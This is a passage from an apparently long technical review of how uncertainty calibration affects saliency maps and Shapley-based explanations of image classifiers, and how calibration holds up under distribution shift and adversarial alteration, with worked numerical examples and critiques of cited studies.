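A now gets three times as much credit as B, instead of less than twice as much. A different error can give B more credit than A. If a network outputs 0.6 instead of 0.3 when only B is visible, and is otherwise calibrated, A gets 0.35 and B gets 0.45.

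A calibration test on ordinary X-rays would miss these errors, since the output for the complete image is still 0.9 in each case. Checking the sum of the credits would miss them too, since the credits still add up to 0.8, as Shapley values should. Such errors are likely because networks seldom see partly hidden images in training.

### The first experiments

Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, tested whether ordinary calibration changes saliency maps. They used five image classifiers, trained on photographs of food, birds or everyday objects, with calibration errors between 0.07 and 0.20. Temperature scaling reduced all five errors to below 0.05. They then compared the maps before and after calibration for 2,500 images from each data set.

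Calibration had little effect on plain gradients and integrated gradients, but a much larger effect on two methods that use only the network's outputs, RISE and Meaningful Perturbation. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages them, giving more weight to those that leave the output high. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest smooth mask that lowers the output the most. Both did better on the deletion test after calibration. Since calibration also lowers the confidence at which a deletion curve starts, Scafarto and colleagues rescaled every curve to start at 1. Maps that marked random regions then scored about the same before and after calibration, so the rescaling did not create the improvement.

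Across a range of temperatures, Meaningful Perturbation's maps scored best at the temperature that calibrated the network. Calibration also made the maps considerably more stable under slight noise in a test on 150 images.

Overconfidence can hurt methods that measure how much the probability drops when a region is hidden. If hiding a region halves a two-class logit from 8 to 4, the probability drops by only 0.018, from 0.9997 to 0.982. If both logits are first divided by a temperature of 4, the probability drops by 0.15, from 0.88 to 0.73. Meaningful Perturbation weighs the drop against a penalty for large masks, so it may ignore an important region when the network is overconfident. A gradient map is less sensitive to overconfidence because, with two classes, temperature scaling changes the gradient by the same factor at every pixel, which leaves the displayed map unchanged.

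Scafarto and colleagues warn that the deletion test seems to favour methods that mark whole regions over those that mark fine detail. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, built calibration into the explanation itself. They assume that an explanation of a poorly calibrated model is of questionable value for decisions, because the model does not reflect reality. Their method explains models of tabular data, such as a patient's age and test results, and calibrates them with a technique named Venn-Abers prediction. It fits isotonic regression to the set-aside cases twice, once with the new patient added as a negative case and once as a positive one. The two fits give a lower probability p₀ and an upper probability p₁, which the method combines into one estimate:

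p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

To find the weight of a feature, the method changes that feature to each of its other possible values, calibrates the output for each, and subtracts the average of these estimates from p. Suppose a smoker's probability of disease lies between 0.60 and 0.70, which gives p = 0.636. Changing only "smoker" to "non-smoker" gives a range of 0.40 to 0.50 and an estimate of 0.455. Smoking therefore has a weight of 0.18, with a range from 0.14 to 0.24. A user can see how much smoking affected the prediction and how firmly the data support that figure.

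The range is somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats the patient's own 0.636 as exact. The method also changes one feature at a time, so, like occlusion, it can count the joint effect of two features twice. Löfström and colleagues tested it on 25 two-class data sets and describe it as fast, reliable, stable and robust. Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2024) extended it to more than two classes, and *Calibrated Explanations for Regression* extends it to numerical predictions.

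### How calibration error lowers a region's measured value

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, worked out what miscalibration does to explanations in theory. They start with global explanations. Let S be a set of regions, f_S the network's output when only S is visible, and f_∅ its output when everything is hidden. The predictive power v(S) is the amount by which the average log loss falls when the network sees S instead of nothing. Decker and colleagues prove that

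v(S) = KL(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S; Y) − CE(f_S)

Here Y is the true class, P_Y is the overall frequency of each class, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

- KL(P_Y ‖ f_∅) is the baseline bias. It is zero if the network, when it sees nothing, outputs the overall class frequencies.
- I(f_S; Y) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the class.
- CE(f_S) is the calibration error when only S is visible, also measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

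The formula follows because the log loss is the sum of calibration error and remaining uncertainty. When only S is visible, the loss equals the initial uncertainty about the class, minus the mutual information, plus the calibration error. When the same blank image hides everything, the loss equals the initial uncertainty plus the baseline bias. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the initial uncertainty.

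The calibration error can outweigh the information. Suppose half of all X-rays show pneumonia and the network outputs 0.5 for a blank image, so the baseline bias is zero. Given only region A, the network predicts with confidence 0.9 and is right 70% of the time. The mutual information is 0.082 and the calibration error is 0.154, so A's predictive power is −0.071. The network appears to do better without A, although A helps it tell sick patients from healthy ones. Given only region B, the network predicts with confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. The calibration error is zero, so B's predictive power equals its mutual information, 0.020. B therefore ranks above A, even though A provides about four times as much information.

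The baseline bias affects a ranking less than calibration error does. A network that output 0.9 for a blank image would add 0.51 to the predictive power of A, B and every other set of regions, so their order would stay the same. Calibration error differs between sets, so it can change the order. If the network is calibrated whatever its input, including a blank image, predictive power equals mutual information.

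### One temperature for each level of hiding

Ordinary temperature scaling fits its single temperature on complete images, and nothing guarantees that this temperature also suits images with large parts missing. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, fits several:

1. Set aside labelled images. Decker and colleagues used 200.
2. Divide the possible share of hidden regions, from 0 to 1, into intervals. They suggest ten.
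3. For each interval, hide random regions in every image so that the hidden share falls in that interval. They made ten altered versions of each image.
4. Fit the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on these altered images.
5. When computing an explanation, divide the logits for each altered image by the temperature for its hidden share.

ReCalX was tested on four image classifiers, with hidden pixels replaced by zeros. DenseNet121 is a convolutional network, and SigLIP classifies images by matching them to text. The table gives the largest calibration error at any level of hiding, measured on at least 5,000 new images.

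| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

These errors are Kullback–Leibler divergences, not gaps in percentage points. For example, a yes-or-no classifier that always reports 0.9 confidence has an error of about 0.26 if it is right 63% of the time, and about 0.008 if it is right 86% of the time.

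Ordinary temperature scaling made the vision transformer's calibration worse. This may be because the transformer was underconfident on complete images, so the fitted temperature was below 1, which also raised its confidence on partly hidden images. On tabular data, ordinary scaling increased the largest calibration error in seven of eight tests, while ReCalX reduced it in all eight, by 7% to 92%. Errors usually grew as more of the input was hidden, but ResNet50's were largest when little was hidden, so no single rule for adjusting the temperature would suit every network.

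ReCalX corrects only the average error at each level of hiding. Half of the two-region image is hidden whether only A or only B is visible, so both cases get the same temperature. No single temperature can lower the overconfident network's 0.7 to 0.5 while leaving its 0.3 unchanged. The errors in the table are also averages within a level, and the error for a particular combination of hidden regions may be much larger.

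### Whether the explanations improve

Decker and colleagues used remove-and-retrain to check whether ReCalX found the features that matter most. They ranked the columns of several data tables by Shapley value, deleted the top-ranked ones and trained new networks on the rest. On an electricity data set, deleting the top three columns raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the ranking from the original outputs. Wherever the two rankings differed, deleting the columns that ReCalX ranked highest raised the loss more. Results were similar on six other data sets and with rankings from LIME.

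These results show that ReCalX is better at finding columns that carry information about the answer, but not necessarily better at finding the columns the original network used.

The stability test measured how much explanations changed after tiny changes to 200 photographs. ReCalX made them more stable in all 48 comparisons, which covered four networks, three explanation methods, two ways of hiding pixels, and the average and largest change. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 42%. For LIME on the vision transformer with zeroed pixels, the average change fell from 1.50 to 1.16. Greater stability is useful, but an explanation that never changed would score perfectly, so this test cannot establish faithfulness either.

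An earlier workshop paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), compared the maps with the parts of each image that people considered important. For Shapley values on DenseNet, the rank correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 after the correction. The share of positive importance inside a box around the labelled object rose only from 0.36 to 0.38. Both measures test plausibility, and agreement with people remained low.

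### The bound for a single explanation

Decker and colleagues also prove a bound for single explanations. Let φ be the list of importances for an image with d regions, and φ* the list the network would have produced if it were calibrated for every set of visible regions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) · Σᵢ (φᵢ − φᵢ*)² ≤ 2 · CE_max + √(8 · ln(1/δ))

where CE_max is the largest calibration error for any set of visible regions. For 95% probability, δ is 0.05 and the square root is about 4.9.

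This is larger than the left-hand side can be. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Two such values can differ by at most 2, so the average squared difference cannot exceed 4. At 95% probability, the inequality therefore holds for every network, however badly calibrated, and gives no information about the explanation. Even at 50% probability the constant is 2.4, while the average squared difference in the opening example was 0.01.

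Even a tight upper bound would not show that poor calibration harms explanations, only that good calibration keeps them close to the ideal. Decker and colleagues cite the bound as evidence that calibration on complete images is not enough, but the errors measured under ordinary temperature scaling are better evidence.

The 2 · CE_max part is more useful because, for Shapley values, it limits the average squared error over many images without any added constant. Pinsker's inequality implies that the average squared error of a probability is at most half the calibration error. Each step in a Shapley value is a difference between two probabilities, and its squared error is at most twice the sum of their squared errors, which gives 2 · CE_max. If the vision transformer's calibration error under ReCalX, 0.008, held for every set of visible regions, the root-mean-square error in a region's importance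 would be at most 0.13. With the uncorrected calibration error of 0.262, the limit would be 0.72. Both limits are loose for an image with 50 regions, where the average credit is at most 0.02, so the case for calibrating single explanations rests mainly on the experiments.

### Whether recalibration changes what is being explained

Recalibration changes the outputs that an explanation uses, so the new explanation may no longer be faithful to the original network. In the opening example, the second network outputs 0.7 when only A is visible, so the correct credit for A in that network is 0.6, even though a better network would give A 0.5.

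Decker and colleagues reply that recalibration is acceptable if it preserves the information in the outputs. They prove that, for any fixed set of visible regions, a correction does this if it is strictly monotonic in each class probability, meaning that a higher probability always stays higher. With three or more classes, temperature scaling does not quite fit this description, because a class's new probability also depends on the other classes. It still preserves the information, since anyone who knows the temperature can reverse the scaling and recover the original probabilities.

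However, their proof covers each set of visible regions separately, while an explanation compares different sets, which may have different temperatures. Suppose a two-class network has a logit of 2 for pneumonia with 20% of the image hidden and 1.5 with 60% hidden. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.82, so hiding more of the image lowers the output. Dividing the logits by temperatures of 4 and 1 changes the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.82, so hiding more of the image raises the output. A region that counted as evidence for pneumonia may then appear to be evidence against it, even though each correction preserved all the information.

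An explanation map can be computed from a network's original probabilities or from its calibrated ones, and the right choice depends on what the user wants to know. A doctor who asks what evidence the network used in an X-ray is better served by the calibrated version, which discounts signals that the network overweights. An engineer looking for faults may need the original version. If the network overweights a metal letter in the X-ray, the letter's inflated contribution is a symptom of the fault, and recalibration would partly hide it. Engineers can compute both maps and investigate regions where they differ sharply. A hospital that shows doctors the recalibrated map should also show the recalibrated confidence, so that the contributions on the map match the number beside it.

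### Explaining why a network is unsure

A saliency map drawn after a prediction has no effect on the network's confidence unless someone uses it to adjust that confidence. In *Multi-Domain Calibration Framework for SAR-XAI*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues do this for search-and-rescue robots by using the map to weight the confidence at each pixel. They report calibration errors between 0.136 and 0.156 for seven kinds of map and conclude that the choice of map affects calibration. But their figures are not evidence about calibration, because they took the "correct" answers from file names. In the AI-generated footage, for instance, they labelled every third frame positive regardless of what it showed.

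Explanations can be more useful for showing why confidence is low. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 0.5 probability of pneumonia, and hiding the shadow of a pacemaker raises this to 0.9. An ordinary saliency map would mark the shadow as evidence against pneumonia. An uncertainty map would mark it as the reason confidence is low, because hiding it lowers the entropy of the prediction from 0.69 to 0.33. A doctor could then order an image from another angle. The uncertainty map also depends on calibration, because the 0.9 comes from an altered image and may be overconfident.

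Low confidence can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, such as a blurred image that fits two diseases equally well, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, often because its training data included few similar cases, and more data can reduce it. *Ensured* (2024) extends Calibrated Explanations to search for changes to a patient's data that would reduce epistemic uncertainty. For example, the probability range for a 19-year-old might be 0.45 to 0.75, but narrow to 0.58 to 0.66 if the age were 40. The patient's age cannot change, but the result suggests that the training data included too few young patients. *Ensured* also ranks alternative explanations by weighing their uncertainty against their probability.

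Uncertainty matters for counterfactuals, since an altered image may change a network's answer simply because it is unlike anything in the training data. Such a change would reveal little about the original decision. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses counterfactuals as its case study for basing explanations on uncertainty, and cites a method that generates them while minimising both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The method favours altered inputs on which the network's answer is more likely to be reliable.

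### Calibrated scores for explanations

A written explanation can make a model's wrong answer about an image more convincing, especially to someone who cannot check it against the image. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tried to counter this for users such as blind people who ask a vision-language model about a photograph. They gave each explanation a score that predicts whether the answer is correct.

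The score has two parts. Visual fidelity is the share of an explanation's claims about the image that a second model confirms. This differs from faithfulness because a claim can be true of the image without having influenced the answer. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out other answers. Software removes the answer options from the explanation, and another model estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each option. The contrastiveness score is the estimate for the chosen answer divided by the sum of the estimates for all options.

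In one example, a model is given a photograph with a clock in it and wrongly answers that it is noon. Its explanation mentions the clock but not the time on it, and cites the shadows as evidence that the sun is at its highest point. The second model confirms only half of the explanation's claims, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation implies "noon" with probability 0.98, but it also implies the correct answer, "afternoon", with probability 0.72, so contrastiveness is only 0.57.

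When used to predict whether an answer was correct, the average of the two scores had an ECE of 0.197 across three models and three sets of questions. Three existing scores, designed for explanations of text, had ECEs between 0.275 and 0.357. An ECE of 0.197 is still large, higher than that of the overconfident 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tested. Visual fidelity alone had an ECE of 0.279 overall and 0.501 on the academic questions of MMMU-Pro.

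He and colleagues then asked people to judge whether a model's answers were correct without seeing the images. For each version of the study, they collected 300 judgments from 30 people on each of two sets of questions. On questions that required common sense, showing the product of the two scores raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone. It also lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points and the rate at which they rejected correct ones by 5.3 points. The accuracy figure excludes people who said they were unsure.

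Participants did about as well when the screen described the same score simply as the AI's confidence. They seem to have used the score as a signal of whether to trust the answer, much as people would use the highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the explanations were faithful. Some of the improvement may also have come from the second model, which had access to the image when the participants did not.

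In a further test, He and colleagues showed participants four different scores under the same label. Better calibrated scores went with better decisions, and differences in ECE accounted for about 60% of the variation in accuracy. But with only four scores, chance alone would produce a relationship at least that strong more than one time in five, so the test is inconclusive. The researchers also recruited native English speakers in the United States online and asked them about everyday images, so the results may not carry over to blind users or to doctors reading scans.

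## What changed or manipulated inputs do to confidence and explanations

Engineers usually fit a temperature, or test an explanation method, on images that resemble the training data, but the inputs a network receives in use can differ from those images. Natural distribution shift comes from new places, people or equipment, such as a different hospital scanner. Corruption, such as fog, blur, sensor noise or heavy compression, degrades an image whose content is familiar. Adversarial alterations are designed to mislead the network and are usually too small for a person to notice. Engineers can judge the effect of fog by averaging over many foggy images, but an adversary deliberately tries to cause mistakes, so the worst result within some limit on the size of the alteration matters more than the average.

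### Why calibration does not carry over

Suppose a car's camera network reports a confidence of 0.8 for a large group of images. It is right on 90% of those taken in clear air and 50% of those taken in fog. In summer three quarters of the images are clear, so its accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80, and it is calibrated. In winter three quarters are foggy and its accuracy is 0.60, although the network is the same and does as well as before in each kind of weather. In general,

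P(correct | confidence p) = Σ_g P(g | p) · acc_g(p)

where g is a kind of image and acc_g(p) is the accuracy on images of that kind that receive confidence p. A calibration test checks only the total. The shares P(g | p) belong to the dataset, and another dataset will have different ones.

A change in how common a disease is also makes a model's confidence miscalibrated. If half the patients in the test data have pneumonia, a calibrated output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the image multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four. In a clinic where one patient in ten has pneumonia, the odds before the scan are 1 to 9. The same image raises them to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31 rather than 0.8.

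Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident can depend on the data. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) compared two models on 2,000 questions about images and 2,000 image captions. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL 7B had a confidence of about 0.999 throughout the questions but answered only 55.6% of them correctly. The much smaller SmolVLM2 was underconfident on the captions, with an ECE of 0.431. Estimates from Erol's reported averages show that Qwen was better calibrated than SmolVLM2 on captions, with an ECE of about 0.09, but worse on questions, at about 0.44 compared with 0.23. The caption figures are rough because the scoring accepts any caption that shares one content word with the reference, which makes a model look more accurate and therefore more underconfident.

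### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of confidence methods under shift. For images, they applied 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities to the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet on the distorted versions of ImageNet. Dropout here means averaging many runs of the network, each with random units switched off.

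| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and mild distortions, but its error grew quickly as the distortion increased. On a dataset of advertisement clicks, it raised the median ECE under shift from 0.097 to 0.113. Ensembles performed best under shift on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. But in a test on bacterial DNA that mixed familiar and unfamiliar classes, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 0.9 or higher.

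Ovadia and colleagues concluded that accuracy and the quality of confidence both get worse as inputs shift further from the training data, whatever the method. Other studies reported the same for several years.

### Newer networks that are underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found networks that did not follow this pattern. They compared three newer image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, a vision transformer and the Swin Transformer). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. The vision transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. The newer networks' calibration errors came from underconfidence.

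The researchers then tested all six on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five came from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The other two contain new photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images collected later using the original procedure, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered images chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them.

As the corruption became more severe, every network made more mistakes, but ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, the older networks became extremely overconfident, while the newer networks' ECE stayed roughly stable.

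Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. In an invented example, a network has an accuracy of 0.86 and an average confidence of 0.77 on familiar images. Under shift, its accuracy falls to 0.66 and its confidence to 0.63, so the gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.03. The gap shrinks because confidence was too low to begin with and then fell less than accuracy, not because the network became better at recognising unfamiliar images. A stronger shift could make it overconfident.

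The same arithmetic shows why correcting these networks' confidence can worsen their calibration on shifted images. A temperature below 1 would raise the example network's confidence on familiar images to the right level, 0.86, but it would also raise confidence on the shifted images, perhaps to 0.74, which is 0.08 too high. Hekler and colleagues tested temperature scaling and three more flexible corrections, all fitted to ordinary ImageNet images. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, and the vision transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. But it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth. The other three corrections also worsened EVA's calibration at those levels, and even on the milder ImageNet-V2. Correction improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

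Correction still helped ResNet and the vision transformer on both sets of new photographs, as expected for networks that start out overconfident. It did little for Swin on any data. After correction, the newer networks still had lower errors than the older ones under severe shift, so correction made them worse only compared with leaving them uncorrected.

Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt for uses that need reliable confidence, and note that temperature scaling easily fixes its calibration error on familiar data. But temperature scaling made ConvNeXt's calibration worse on ImageNet-A. An engineer has to decide whether to calibrate for the images the network will usually receive or leave it somewhat underconfident as a safety margin for unusual ones. With that margin, a hospital that sends low-confidence scans to a doctor will send more of them.

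### What happened on medical images

Hekler and colleagues next adapted ResNet, ConvNeXt, the vision transformer and BEiT to four medical tasks. They started each network from its ImageNet weights, trained a new final layer, and then trained the whole network.

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four classes |
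| Children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |

The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. ResNet is the oldest of the four designs, so age does not explain the difference. The researchers suggest that convolutions suit medical images because they detect local patterns such as edges and textures, but they did not test this explanation. The breast result is weak evidence. If a fifth of the 780 images were in the test set, the 15 bins used to calculate the ECE would hold only about ten images each on average.

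Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable corrections on the medical images, whereas isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves did best on ImageNet. Correction helped about as much on skin lesions as on photographs, but less on the other three tasks.

The unusual behaviour under shift also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images, including some that occur in clinics, such as black corners or lettering. Calibration error rose along with mistakes for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's calibration error rose least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy throughout. The researchers infer that the newer networks' stability on ImageNet came from extensive training on similar photographs, not from their architecture. A hospital using the same design therefore cannot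 rely on its record on photographs.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with satellite images. It tested 16 image encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, by training a simple classifier on top of each. Every encoder did worse as corruption increased. On two datasets where all encoders received the same colour images, simulated cloud raised the average ECE from 0.023 to 0.44 for encoders trained on satellite images, and from 0.024 to 0.25 for those trained on everyday photographs. These classifiers were almost calibrated before the shift, so they had no underconfidence to offset its effect. This probably explains why the results differ from those for ConvNeXt on ImageNet.

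Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15, yet a rule that let the classifiers abstain when their confidence was low withheld almost no predictions. Temperature scaling and ensembles could not offset the effects of the cloud. A more complex classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

### What helps when the data change

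In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) looked for remedies for poor calibration when the data change. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks and tested them on real changes in the data instead of artificial corruption. Four of the tasks were medical, with changes such as new mammography scanners and different stains for tissue samples.

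Networks built on a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Ensembles improved on single networks. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave the lowest error on shifted data, while scaling the average often gave the lowest error on familiar data.

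For a single network, the best remedy was to add photographs of textures to the data used to fit the correction, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. Although textures are unrelated to mammograms, temperature scaling with them did at least as well as a method designed for shift. This is probably because the correction is then fitted partly to the network's behavior on unfamiliar input, which leads to lower confidence. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse when calibration under shift improved. Adding textures often made calibration worse in ensembles, so this advice applies only to single networks.

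### Changing confidence but not the answer

Adversarial changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, but they can also change the network's confidence while leaving the predicted class the same. If a hospital used confidence to decide which scans doctors review, an attacker could lower the confidence of correct predictions to overload doctors with routine cases, or raise the confidence of wrong ones so that mistakes went unreviewed. Monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal this, because the predicted classes would not change.

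*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack on a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.70% to 47.23% without changing its accuracy. The attack could change the brightness of each pixel by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested a network that reads German road signs with 97.2% accuracy. Altering the images to lower its confidence reduced the average from 0.98 to 0.59 and raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.396. Altering them to raise its confidence increased the ECE only to 0.029, although average confidence reached 0.998 and 2.8% of the signs were still misread. Confidence on the misread signs must have averaged at least about 0.9, even if the network was fully confident in every sign it read correctly.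 An attack can therefore make a network highly confident in nearly all its mistakes while the ECE stays low. Software built to detect ordinary adversarial images was generally less reliable at detecting these attacks.

Engineers can limit the damage with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about every alteration up to a given size. One way to get it is to add random noise to the image many times and combine the answers. For each prediction, this can guarantee that the class will not change and that the confidence will stay between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Emde and colleagues use these limits to bound the Brier score of the predicted class over N test cases:

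worst Brier score = (1/N) · [Σ over correct answers (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong answers u²]

A network that gives 100 answers with confidence 0.8 and gets 80 right has a Brier score of 0.16. If every confidence is guaranteed to stay between 0.7 and 0.9, the worst possible score is 0.234.

In the same example, the ECE can rise from 0 to 0.42 if confidence moves to 0.7 for the correct answers and 0.9 for the wrong ones. The ECE can jump when outputs barely change, so moving each confidence by only 0.001 could already raise it to 0.32. A buyer therefore learns more about how much an attack could hurt decisions from the bound on the Brier score or the change in average confidence.

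### Changing the map but not the answer

A saliency map can also change while the prediction stays the same. Gradient maps are especially prone to this because the slope of a network's score can jump even where the score changes smoothly. Suppose the score is the larger of two regions' brightness values, max(x₁, x₂), which a network with rectified linear units can compute exactly. When the values are 0.501 and 0.500, the score is 0.501, and the gradient attributes it entirely to region 1. Swapping the two values leaves the score unchanged but moves the entire attribution to region 2. Integrated gradients with a black baseline jump in the same way. Shapley values only change from 0.251 and 0.250 to 0.250 and 0.251, because they also include what each region would add alone.

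Each gradient map in this example correctly shows which region the score would follow if the brightness changed a little more. But *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that users may expect one explanation for each prediction, so explanations that change easily cast doubt on all of them. It also notes that people can manipulate methods such as LIME to give explanations that do not match the model's behaviour. An engineer can detect unstable maps by adding slight noise to an image several times and comparing the resulting maps. Decker and colleagues' recalibration method reduced such instability but did not remove it.

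A stable explanation map also does not guarantee that the model's confidence is sound. Obadinma and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for a few images on which they had changed the model's confidence by at least ten percentage points. The maps looked almost the same before and after the change.

### Whether robustness improves calibration

*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) links a network's calibration on an image to how easily altering that image changes the network's answer. The study measured the smallest alteration that would change the answer for each test image, and sorted the images by this measure into ten equal groups. The network tended to be most overconfident on the images that needed the smallest alterations, while its ECE was close to zero on those that needed the largest. Images that need only a small alteration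 lie close to the boundary between two classes, where confidence ought to be low but often is not. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where the network was fairly well calibrated on the tenth of images that needed the smallest alterations.

Qin and colleagues used this pattern to improve label smoothing. Their method lowers the target probability most for groups of training images that are easy to alter, and adjusts it after each pass through the data:

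new target = old target − α · (confidence − accuracy)

The method takes confidence and accuracy from similar images in a held-out set, and α sets the step size. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.167 to 0.064 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 0.107 to 0.069 on corrupted ImageNet images. An ordinary ensemble of five networks reached 0.065 and 0.042, respectively, but needed much more computation.

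This method trains on unaltered images, so its success does not show that robust networks are calibrated. Developers usually make a network robust through adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reported that networks trained this way tend to be less overconfident than others. Another comparison of image classifiers, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025, not the satellite study of the same title), reproduced the result on similar networks. The average ECE was 0.088 for the robust networks and 0.272 for the standard ones. Across a broad and varied set of networks, however, adversarial training made calibration worse.

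The figures from Emde and colleagues suggest how both findings can be true. Before any attack, their adversarially trained ImageNet network had an ECE of 9.03%, compared with 3.70% for the standard one. Attacks that raised its confidence in its own answers lowered the ECE to 0.91%, so the network must have been underconfident. Adversarial training can thus improve the calibration of a very overconfident network but worsen that of a nearly calibrated one. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, argue that ordinary adversarial training mainly addresses overconfidence, and propose adding examples on which the network is underconfident.

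Adversarial training protected the ImageNet network against attacks on its confidence. Its largest ECE at the same limit was 13.54%, compared with 47.23% for the standard network. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained network had a higher ECE without any attack (20.69%) than the standard network had under the most damaging of the four attacks (18.79%).

A temperature below 1 can correct uniform underconfidence, but not a poor ranking of answers by confidence. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compared many adversarial training methods and found that several made networks more accurate on altered images but worse at giving their mistakes lower confidence than their correct answers. A hospital that used such a network and reviewed the least confident tenth of its scans would catch fewer errors. Resistance to deliberate alterations also does not imply resistance to corruption such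 as fog or noise. *Beyond Accuracy* found no significant correlation between the two in its varied set of networks.

Bad calibration can make a network look robust when it is not. Many robustness tests search for harmful changes to the input by following the gradient of the network's probabilities. This gradient almost vanishes when confidence is extremely close to 1, so the search fails. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) showed that simple temperature scaling before the test significantly reduced the apparent robustness of overconfident models. Extremely underconfident models needed a more careful search for the temperature. Testers should therefore recalibrate a network before measuring its robustness.

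### Whether robust networks are easier to explain

Adversarial training has a clearer effect on saliency maps. The gradient map of an ordinary network is often a scatter of noisy dots, while that of an adversarially trained one marks fewer pixels, which tend to follow the outlines people see. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) traces this to a hidden penalty in the training. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the worst loss L an adversary can cause is approximately

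L(x) + ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Training against the worst case therefore also shrinks the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This penalty pushes small values towards zero as hard as large ones, so many pixels end up with almost no gradient. A penalty on squares would push less as a value shrank, so many small values would remain.

Adversarial training produces clearer saliency maps by changing the network itself, so it does not help explain a network that a hospital already uses. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that this training usually made maps more stable when the input changed slightly, but could make them less stable under alterations that preserved the prediction, which is when a user would most expect the same explanation. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training reduced this instability and kept most of the robustness, and people rated the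 resulting explanations higher.

The benefit may also be limited to images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* notes that, in other kinds of data, a robust network may use patterns people don't recognise, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

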